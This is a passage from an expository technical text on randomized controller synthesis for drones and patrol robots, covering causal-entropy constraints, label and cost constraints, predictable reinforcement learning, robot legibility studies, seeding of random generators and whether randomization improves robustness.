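In games without chance, the two versions are closely related. While respecting the limit, the controller in the counter game can guarantee at most 2 bits of causal entropy, which is log₂ of the width of 4. The backward calculation for entropy is the same as for width, but on a logarithmic scale. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues state that, for games without chance, a program can convert any cap into an equivalent entropy requirement.

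Before it deals with randomness, their method simplifies the problem:

1. It adds a clock and a record of progress on the task to each state, so that every run ends and its last state shows whether it met the soft constraint.
2. It works backwards from the end and removes every state from which the opponent could break the hard constraint. In the counter game, this removes any position where the counter is at 2 or −2 and the opponent moves next.
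3. It merges the remaining end states into two, success and failure.

After the second step, any controller that uses only the remaining states satisfies the hard constraint. The remaining tradeoff is between success and entropy, and the best available combinations form the Pareto front, where one can rise only if the other falls. When there is no opponent, the program finds points on the front by solving the soft Bellman equations with a reward of 1 for success. A higher rationality coefficient λ gives more success and less entropy.

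### One choice between success and failure

The smallest example has one choice between two actions, one leading to success and the other to failure. The equations give success a weight of e^λ and failure a weight of 1, so the probability of success is e^λ/(1 + e^λ).

| λ | Probability of success | Causal entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.840 |
| ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | 0.8 | 0.722 |
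| 2 | 0.881 | 0.527 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.130 |

If the probability of success must be at least 0.8, then e^λ must be at least 4, and the controller can have at most 0.722 bits of entropy.

In larger problems nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the program searches for it. It first solves the two extremes, λ = 0 and unlimited λ. It then tries λ = 1 and keeps doubling until the entropy falls to the required level or below, then repeatedly halves the interval between the last two values. Suppose the designer requires success of at least 0.8 and entropy of at least 0.7 bits. At λ = 1 success is too low, and at λ = 2 entropy is too low. The midpoint, 1.5, gives success of 0.818 but entropy of only 0.685 bits. The next two midpoints, 1.25 and 1.375, both give too little success. The one after that, 1.4375, meets both requirements, with success of 0.808 and entropy of 0.705 bits.

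The program can often stop earlier by averaging results it already has, because combinations between two points on the front are also achievable. Giving the results for λ = 1 and λ = 1.5 weights of 0.2 and 0.8 yields success of 0.80 and 0.716 bits, which would have ended this search after three values of λ.

The search can also prove that a requirement is impossible. At λ = 1, the highest total of success probability and entropy in nats that any controller can reach is 1.313. Success of 0.8 with 0.75 bits of entropy, or 0.520 nats, adds up to 1.320, so no controller provides both. The search fails to finish only if the requirement lies exactly on the front and no tested λ hits it. For example, success of 0.8 with the maximum entropy possible at that level requires λ = ln 4, which repeated halving approaches but never reaches.

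Because few designers know how many bits of entropy to ask for, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues let them specify percentages of the available range. In the single choice, success ranges from 0.5 to 1 and entropy from 0 to 1 bit, so asking for 60% of the range of success means 0.8. The designer can achieve any pair of percentages for success and entropy that adds up to 100 or less by mixing the two extreme controllers.

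The right λ depends on how many ways there are to fail. If the environment is deterministic and there is no opponent, the controller gives every successful behaviour the same probability, which is what a tester wants, and gives each failure e^−λ times that probability. But if only one behaviour in a billion succeeds, λ must be about 22 for success to be 80% likely. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report that in practice λ = 100 gives a nearly optimal controller, so the doubling stage is short.

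### When the opponent leaves entropy to spare

An opponent may be able to reduce the controller's chance of success with one move and its entropy with another. At each of the opponent's turns, the controller can therefore rely only on combinations of success and entropy that it can achieve after every possible move. If the opponent doesn't make the move that reduces entropy the most, the controller has more entropy than it needs. The controller then raises λ until its entropy falls to the required level, which increases its chance of success. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this entropy matching.

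In the counter game, the most random controller that guarantees success with probability 1/2 starts with λ = ln 3, or about 1.10. Its first-move probabilities are the same as in Fremont and Seshia's construction. It guarantees 1.79 bits over the whole game, compared with 1 bit for the coin-tossing controller that satisfied the same cap.

If the controller starts by staying at 0, it relies on 1 bit of entropy from its second move, because it will have only two safe options if the opponent moves down. If the opponent also stays at 0, the controller has three safe options, and one of them, moving up, ensures success. With λ still at 1.10, it would move up with probability 0.6 and have 1.37 bits, more than it needs. Raising λ to 1.92 reduces the entropy to 1 bit and increases the probability of success to 0.77. In their worked example, Fremont and Seshia discard one of the three moves in the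 same position and choose between the other two with equal probability. This also gives 1 bit, but it guarantees success only half the time.

To plan such adjustments, the program stores an approximate Pareto front for every state. If the approximation is too coarse to determine whether a controller exists, the program refines it and tries again.

### Mixing two controllers

The shortcut of averaging two points on the front requires a controller that achieves the average. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give a formula that averages the two controllers' action probabilities separately in each state. But their proof that the average is achievable uses a different controller, which picks one of the two at the start and follows it to the end. The two methods give the same result when the controller makes only one choice, but they can differ over several choices, so the formula may not achieve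 the intended average.

Suppose a drone has to make two correct turns in a row, and a wrong turn ends the task. With λ = 0, it turns correctly with probability 2/3 at the first junction and 1/2 at the second. The three possible outcomes are then equally likely, so the drone succeeds a third of the time and has 1.58 bits of entropy. With a very large λ, it almost always succeeds and has almost no entropy. Averaging these results with equal weights gives a success rate of 2/3 and 0.79 bits of entropy.

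| How the drone combines the two controllers | Probability of success | Causal entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Averages their probabilities at each junction | 0.625 | 1.33 |
| Picks one by a fair coin before take-off | 0.667 | 1.25 |

The first method makes the two turns correct with probabilities 5/6 and 3/4, so the drone succeeds with probability only 5/8. This breaks the soft constraint, which requires the pair of controllers to succeed with probability at least 2/3. The method uses the same weights at both junctions, even though a drone that has turned correctly is more likely to be following the careful controller. If the weight on the careful controller rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a correct first turn, the second turn is correct with probability 0.8 and the probability of success returns to 2/3.

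The mistake affects only the formula for extracting the controller. It doesn't change the program's answer about whether an improviser exists, because the average is still achievable.

Choosing at the start has two drawbacks for a patrol. The choice has to stay secret, because an observer who learns it faces only 0.79 bits of uncertainty, the average of the two controllers' entropies. The drone also has to remember the choice. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a survey of controllers generated from specifications, reports a general consensus that simple controllers are better because they cost less to produce and maintain. In this example, a designer can avoid the mixture by using a single controller with λ = ln 4, which has the same success and the same 1.25 bits and needs no memory beyond the current state.

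### What the experiments measured

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested their program on the certification scenario. The two drones flew on square grids, four to seven cells on a side, with four houses near the middle. At each house, the other drone turned back with a probability between 1/100 and 1/50, which the opponent could vary from state to state. Tasks lasted 6 to 18 time steps, and each drone moved once per step.

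The program produced controllers that met their specifications, as its design guarantees. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the encoded problem, which grew roughly in proportion to the number of time steps. For games, the theoretical limit on running time also grows with the number of values of λ the program has to try, but in practice this number stayed far below the worst case.

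These runs measure synthesis on small maps, with no faults to find, no attacks to prevent and no observer trying to predict the controllers. The researchers list wider applications and games with imperfect information as future work. Such games matter for patrols because a real guard seldom knows where the intruder is.

### Choosing what has to vary

High entropy over paths may not help if an attacker only needs to predict something simpler, such as which room a robot will enter. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) describes a patrol robot that passes through one of two rooms, with a million possible paths through the larger and a thousand through the smaller. If all paths are equally likely, the robot enters the larger room 99.9% of the time. Its path has 19.9 bits of entropy, but its choice of room has only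 0.01 bits. Choosing the room with a fair coin flip, and then a path through it uniformly at random, lowers the path's entropy to 15.9 bits but raises the room's to 1 bit.

Gittis and colleagues therefore let the designer label each behaviour, for example by the room it uses, and set a minimum and a maximum probability for each label. The idea builds on *Labelled Control Improvisation* (Vin and Fremont, 2021), which gave every behaviour exactly one label. Using several soft constraints instead would have made the computation time grow exponentially.

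The designer can also set a minimum and a maximum probability for each behaviour within a label. The minimum is useful in testing, where a maximum alone allowed a generator to leave out all of the five faulty behaviours out of a hundred. Labels also help in testing. In an example with five computers exchanging messages, a connection can fail in far more ways than it can end cleanly, and tests drawn uniformly would mostly be long because there are exponentially more long sequences than short ones. With two labels, the tester can make sure both kinds of ending appear often enough.

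As a third addition, Gittis and colleagues limit the expected cost, so a designer can ask how much longer the average patrol must take to make the route sufficiently varied. An ordinary soft constraint might require a journey to cost at most 5 with probability 0.9, but it treats a journey that costs 6 the same as one that costs 100,000.

The method works in two stages to find the lowest-cost distribution that meets the randomness requirements. One example in the paper has seven behaviours with costs from 1 to 7. The behaviours with costs 1, 2, 4 and 7 have the first label, and those with costs 3, 5 and 6 have the second. Each behaviour must have a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 within its label, and each label must have a probability of at least 0.2.

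1. Within each label, every behaviour first gets the minimum of 0.1. The cheapest then get as much of the remaining probability as the maximum allows. The first label's probabilities become 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, with an average cost of 2.2. The second label's become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, with an average cost of 4.1.
2. The more expensive label gets its minimum of 0.2 and the cheaper one gets 0.8. The overall average is 0.8 × 2.2 + 0.2 × 4.1 = 2.58.

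If the designer's limit on the average cost is below 2.58, no improviser exists. Real problems have too many behaviours to list, so the program groups them by label and cost, counts the behaviours in each group, and assigns probability to whole groups. Another version of the method chooses the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies the label and cost constraints, so the designer does not have to set limits for individual behaviours.

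### The price of variety on a delivery map

Gittis and colleagues tested this on a delivery robot that must visit several drop-off points and recharge at one of three stations along the way. The robot is vulnerable while recharging, so an attacker should not be able to predict which station it will use. On a six-by-six map, a controller with no labels used the lowest-cost station in every route they sampled. With labels, they required the probability of using each station to be between 0.3 and 0.4 and chose the highest-entropy distribution within a cost limit of 30. The robot then used the three stations about equally, and its average cost rose from 8.7 to 21.4.

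The rise in cost reflects a change of objective as well as the requirement to balance the stations. The first controller minimized cost within a cap on each route's probability, while the second maximized entropy and could incur any cost up to the limit. A controller that balanced the stations at minimum cost might come in considerably below 21.4, but Gittis and colleagues don't give that figure.

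The computation was also slow. The exact method took seven to nine hours on the six-by-six map, using a 64-core computer, and did not finish a seven-by-seven map within 24 hours. An approximate method took less than half an hour on the smaller map and also solved the larger one, but its guarantees are much looser. With a nominal cap of 0.001% on each route, it could guarantee only that no route had a probability above 0.1% at its tightest setting, or 10% at its loosest. Neither method finished an eight-by-eight map in 24 hours.

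The method does not model an opponent and handles only behaviours of limited length. Removing that limit raises a problem that Fremont and Seshia noted in 2018: a controller with infinitely many behaviours can make each one arbitrarily unlikely, so a fixed cap on each behaviour's probability does not constrain it. *Control Improvisation for infinite regular languages and feature-based parameters*, a bachelor's thesis by van de Glind (2023), extends the original method to infinitely many behaviours and lets two of its parameters depend on a feature of the behaviour, such as its length.

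The version of the theory published in 2021 allows for both an opponent and chance but counts every difference between actions. The 2022 version, by Gittis and colleagues, lets the designer choose which differences matter but assumes that nobody interferes. A patrol facing an active intruder would need a version that allows for an opponent and lets the designer choose which differences matter. Gittis and colleagues said they were working on a version with labels and an opponent, but Fremont's own list of papers on the theory, as of January 2026, includes nothing later than their 2022 paper.

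## When a predictable controller is safer

The methods for building random controllers treat any observer as an opponent. But most people near a robot, a drone or a car only want to keep out of its way, which is easier when they know what it will do next.

### Training a robot to be predictable

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward a robot for moving in ways that others can anticipate. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, add such a reward. Their method maximizes

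(discounted reward) − k · (entropy rate)

where k sets how much predictability counts. The entropy rate is the same average entropy per step that some patrol designers maximize.

To minimize it, they give each step a cost, the entropy of the next state, so that the entropy rate is the average cost. Standard planning methods can't use this cost directly, because it depends on the policy's own probabilities as well as on the state and action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore substitute a cost that counts only the uncertainty remaining once the action is known. If P(x, u, y) is the probability that action u takes the robot from state x to state y, the substitute is

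s(x, u) = −Σ over y of P(x, u, y) log P(x, u, y)

The drone chooses between a sheltered street and a windy one that leads to four equally likely places. The substitute cost is 0 bits for the sheltered street and 2 bits for the windy one. If the drone chooses by tossing a fair coin, the substitute cost averages 1 bit, but the true entropy is 2 bits because the coin toss adds 1 bit.

The substitute is never larger than the true entropy, and the two are equal for a deterministic policy. A standard theorem guarantees that some deterministic policy π̂ has the lowest average substitute cost. Writing h for the true entropy rate and h_s for the substitute, any other policy π satisfies

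h(π̂) = h_s(π̂) ≤ h_s(π) ≤ h(π)

so π̂ also has the lowest true entropy rate. A deterministic policy isn't necessarily predictable, since a drone that always takes the windy street still has 2 bits of entropy. The method also can't be reversed to design patrols. Always taking the windy street gives the highest substitute cost, but taking it four times in five gives more entropy.

In a simulated grid, robots trained this way took the dry path around a slippery floor, where robots sometimes spin at random. In another grid, they gave up a little reward to switch off moving obstacles before crossing. On a simulated highway, cars slowed down and stopped overtaking. With k = 1, reward per time step fell by about 9% compared with PPO, a standard training algorithm. Total reward still rose, from 18.9 to 20.9, because the episodes lasted longer.

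Simulated walking robots gave up more at high values of k. These figures are for deterministic versions of the trained policies.

| Robot | Reward with PPO | Reward with k = 0.05 | Reward with k = 0.5 | Entropy rate with PPO | Entropy rate with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,145 | 3,414 | 1,212 | 0.74 | −1.98 |
| Ant | 3,014 | 3,185 | 1,218 | 0.52 | −6.44 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,192 | 5,116 | 4,463 | 0.82 | −0.97 |

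Entropy can be negative when states are continuous. Here it is the average logarithm of a learned model's squared error in predicting the next state, so the Walker's drop of 2.72 means that its typical squared error fell by a factor of about 15. Reward also fell, by about 60% for the Walker and the Ant and by 14% for the HalfCheetah. The small differences at k = 0.05 may be due to chance, because every reward in the table has a standard deviation above 1,000. At k = 0.5, the Ant's episodes lasted 986 steps on average. The standard version of that task gives one point for each step the Ant stays upright, so most of its 1,218 points probably came from staying upright.

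The observer in these experiments was a neural network trained on the robot's movements. A passer-by has no such training, and even a drone that follows a published list of orders will surprise a passer-by who hasn't seen the list.

### What people beside a robot can anticipate

In human-robot interaction research, a motion is predictable if someone who knows the robot's goal would expect it, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it early from the motion. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) expresses the difference in probabilities. The most predictable motion maximizes P(motion | goal), and the most legible one maximizes P(goal | motion).

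Suppose a robot faces two neighbouring doors and is heading for the one on the right. People expect it to start straight ahead with probability 0.8, whichever door is its goal. They expect it to swing wide to the right with probability 0.2 if its goal is the right door, and 0.01 if its goal is the left door. Starting straight ahead is more predictable, but an observer who sees it will still give each door a 50% chance. Swinging wide raises the probability of the right door to 0.2/0.21, or 95%.

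Goyal and colleagues tested five ways for a robot to move in a corridor two metres wide, where 45 people repeatedly met it head-on. They measured how long before the closest approach the person and the robot had settled on paths that would keep them comfortably apart.

| How the robot moved | Time in hand (seconds) | Competence rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Signalled its destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |
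| Avoided collisions without signalling | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| Chose a side at random and signalled it early | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| Chose the side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 | 5.66 |
| Reinforced whichever side was emerging | 1.63 | 5.75 |

The robot that signalled its destination was predictable by the standard definition, because it took the efficient path to a known place. It did worst because people in a corridor need to know which side the robot will pass on. For the robot that chose its side at random, that side was uncertain by a full bit before each encounter, yet this robot resolved the conflict almost a second earlier than the one that didn't signal. People also changed speed less abruptly beside it. Randomness did little harm here because the robot showed which side it had chosen in time.

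Goyal and colleagues chose the timing measure after seeing the data, and in their questionnaire they found no significant difference in how quickly people felt they could tell where the robot was going. The two adaptive robots also did more of the avoiding, so better signalling may not explain all of their advantage. In a second study, another 45 people answered questions about a recording as they walked. The adaptive robots still resolved conflicts earlier, but people no longer rated them differently from the robot that didn't signal.

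Evidence is mixed on whether legible or predictable robots make people feel safer. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) reviews an experiment in which legible motion let people infer a robot's goal in 33% less time but did not make them feel safer. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion improved perceived safety, comfort and trust. In *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), people who worked close to a robot felt safer the more predictable they found it, but this is a correlation, and people who already feel safe may judge a robot to be more predictable.

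*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot move smoothly and repeatably in normal use, and more predictably as it becomes less certain. This is the opposite of the advice for a patrol, where an uncertain guard has more reason to randomize.

### Checking, replaying and explaining random choices

Inspectors also benefit from predictability. A deterministic controller that passes a test will pass it again if the situation is exactly the same, while a randomized one may not. If a randomized controller fails a test once in 1,000 runs on average, 1,000 runs have a 37% chance of showing no failure. An inspector needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

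Randomness also makes accidents harder to reconstruct, because a rerun may turn out differently. Computers usually produce random numbers with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence. Logging the seed solves most of the problem, because the same seed always gives the same sequence. An operator who also records the software version and the sensor readings can replay every choice. To prove that they didn't pick a convenient seed afterwards, the operator can publish a cryptographic hash of the seed before the flight. Anyone can later check the seed against the hash, but the hash doesn't reveal the seed, provided that the seed is too long to guess.

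A replay shows which random number the controller drew, but that is a poor explanation to give someone hit by a drone that turned left. The operator has to justify including left among the options and giving it the probability it had. People made those decisions in advance, so the operator can document them before the drone flies.

A proof that a randomized controller obeys its safety rules can cover every random choice the controller could make. The checker treats each choice as though an opponent made it and searches for any sequence of choices that causes a collision. The method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues guarantees hard constraints in this way before it adds any randomness. As with a deterministic controller, the proof holds only for the model. It usually has to cover more states, though, because a random controller can reach more of them.

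Soft constraints are harder to enforce after an accident. A controller that must succeed with probability 0.8 is allowed to fail one run in five, so a single failure doesn't show that it broke its specification.

### A random source that somebody can guess

All the entropy figures for policies assume that nobody can predict the draws. Suppose a drone picks one of the 24 delivery orders each night for 30 nights. Under that assumption, its schedule has 30 × 4.58 ≈ 137.5 bits of entropy. But suppose its software seeds its random number generator only once, with the minute when somebody switched the drone on, and an observer knows the hour. There are then 60 possible seeds and at most 60 possible schedules, so the real entropy is no more than 5.9 bits. An observer with a copy of the software can rule out all but three or four seeds after one night, and will usually know the rest of the month's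 schedule after two.

Ian Goldberg and David Wagner found this weakness in the Netscape browser (*Randomness and the Netscape Browser*, 1996). The browser generated its secret keys from the time of day and two numbers identifying running programs, so there were few enough possible keys for an attacker to try them all.

A long seed doesn't help if the generator is weak. Anyone who sees 624 complete outputs in a row from the Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, can calculate all the later ones, even though its numbers look random in most statistical tests. Each patrol needs a cryptographic generator, which resists this kind of reconstruction, and a fresh seed from an unpredictable physical source, such as electrical noise. If the seed were reused, the log that lets investigators replay last night's choices would also reveal tomorrow's.

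### Does randomness protect against a wrong model?

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also recommend randomizing when a planner works from an idealized model. They describe randomization as known to make policies more robust against worst-case deviations, but this is true of only some deviations.

The main positive results come from *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021). Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximizes reward plus a multiple of the policy's entropy, the same trade-off that the rationality coefficient controls. Eysenbach and Levine prove that maximizing this objective also maximizes the worst-case reward when an adversary can alter the rewards within a limited budget.

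They use an example with two actions, worth 2 and 1. In a simplified version of their budget, the sum over actions of e^(original reward − altered reward) can be at most e^ε. With ε = 1, an adversary can push the reward of a policy that always takes the better action arbitrarily close to 1. The maximum-entropy policy takes the better action 73% of the time, and the most damaging change makes both actions worth 1.31. Its worst case is better because the actions share a budget, so the more the adversary cuts one reward, the less it can cut the other.

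Eysenbach and Levine give a lower bound on the worst-case reward under errors in the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions. The bound requires training on a more pessimistic reward, based on the sum of the original reward's logarithm and the next state's entropy. It covers a set of altered dynamics at least as large, in their measure, as the policy's entropy.

The printed bound omits the adversary's budget. In a one-step problem with two equally likely actions, a deterministic next state and a fixed reward of 10, the formula gives a guaranteed reward of 20. Subtracting the budget inside the exponential corrects this but gives a weaker guarantee than the printed formula.

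Eysenbach and Levine's experiments show the benefit of randomness. In one, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The deterministic policy almost always hit it, while the randomized one often went around. In another, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both policies could handle small shifts, only the randomized one could handle 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither could handle more. Robustness required a large weight on entropy, and Eysenbach and Levine warn that this robustness may not extend to the kinds of error that control engineers usually consider.

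They also note that noise during training prepares a controller for disturbances. A controller can get this benefit without acting randomly in use, by training with noise and then always taking its average action.

A drone's choice between two routes shows when random choices help in themselves. The drone earns 10 points for taking the north route or 9 for the south, and loses 6 if it meets a crane that is missing from its map.

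| Policy | Crane equally likely on either route | Worst position, fixed before the draw | Crane always on the chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always north | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Always south | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Fair coin | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Randomizing is best only in the middle column, where the crane is in the worst place for the policy but can't be on both routes. If the crane's position doesn't depend on the policy, always going north is best on average. Always going north is also best if the crane can turn up on whichever route the drone picks, because flipping a coin would only put the drone on the poorer route half the time.

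The last column illustrates a general result about robust Markov decision processes, in which nature chooses the worst transition probabilities from a permitted set. If nature chooses separately for each state and action, the value of a state is

V(s) = max over π of Σ over a of π(a) · min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ over s′ of P(s′) V(s′)]

Each minimum is a fixed number for its action, whatever the policy's probabilities. The policy is averaging fixed numbers, as in the ordinary Bellman equation, so a deterministic policy does as well as any randomized one. If nature makes one choice that covers all the actions in a state, the minimum moves outside the sum:

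V(s) = max over π, min over P in 𝒫(s), of Σ over a of π(a) · [r(s, a) + γ Σ over s′ of P(s′ | a) V(s′)]

The worst choice now depends on the policy's probabilities, and randomizing can help.

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) applies both cases to teams of machines. Some members are secretly compromised and can replace their assigned actions with harmful ones. If they see the team's plan for the current step before replacing their actions, some deterministic policy is optimal. If they have to choose without seeing the plan, randomizing can be essential. The value of randomizing therefore depends on whether the harmful choice can be based on the action drawn, which is also why a guard's nightly draw has to stay secret.

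Most model errors, such as a wrong estimate of the drone's weight, don't adapt to the drone's choice of route as an attacker would. Randomizing prevents the drone from failing in the same way on every flight, but it also exposes the drone to more of the model's mistakes. Suppose one of 20 routes has an unmapped hazard that destroys any drone that flies it, and service ends after the first loss. Over 100 flights, an operator who keeps to one route has a 5% chance of losing a drone, while an operator who draws a route at random for each flight has a 99.4% chance. Randomizing helps find hazards in tests, but in service, a route that drones have flown safely many times has an advantage that entropy doesn't measure.

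### What to fix and what to randomize

A designer can often protect bystanders and maintain security by fixing the behaviour bystanders rely on and randomizing only among the acceptable options that remain. A delivery drone could always fly at the same height and speed, give way to people and land on marked pads, but visit its stops in a random order. In control improvisation, the rules for bystanders become hard constraints, and the randomness requirement applies to the behaviours those constraints allow.

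Each rule reduces the entropy of the drone's route. If residents want the drone to visit the house beside the school first, before the children arrive, only six of the 24 possible orders remain. The entropy falls from 4.58 to 2.58 bits, and a thief's chance of guessing the whole order rises from one in 24 to one in six.

The designer can also choose when to reveal each random choice. The corridor robot picked its side at random but gave people over a second to react. A drone could show a light on the side it is about to turn towards. Five seconds' warning lets a cyclist brake but doesn't help a thief who needs two minutes to reach the next house. This works as long as bystanders need less warning than an attacker does. If the drone flies straight towards its next house for three minutes, its path gives the thief enough warning even without a light.

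If the thief is standing beside the cyclist, both see the same signal and need it equally soon, so no choice of probabilities can make the drone easier for the cyclist to predict without helping the thief just as much. The operator could instead send the route privately to people who need it, although any of them might leak it. A locked cargo box would make a correct prediction less useful to the thief. If neither is possible, the designer has to decide which harm matters more. A collision is possible on every trip through a crowd, so a machine with no known enemies should usually move predictably to protect bystanders.

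Sometimes the person a controller must protect is also the one who exploits its predictability. Adam Millard-Ball argues in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that pedestrians who know a self-driving car will always stop for them can step into the road whenever they like. A car that stopped only some of the time would deter them, but it would also hit some of those who stepped out. Stopping therefore has to be a hard constraint, and any deterrent has to come from elsewhere, such as fences or fines for crossing.
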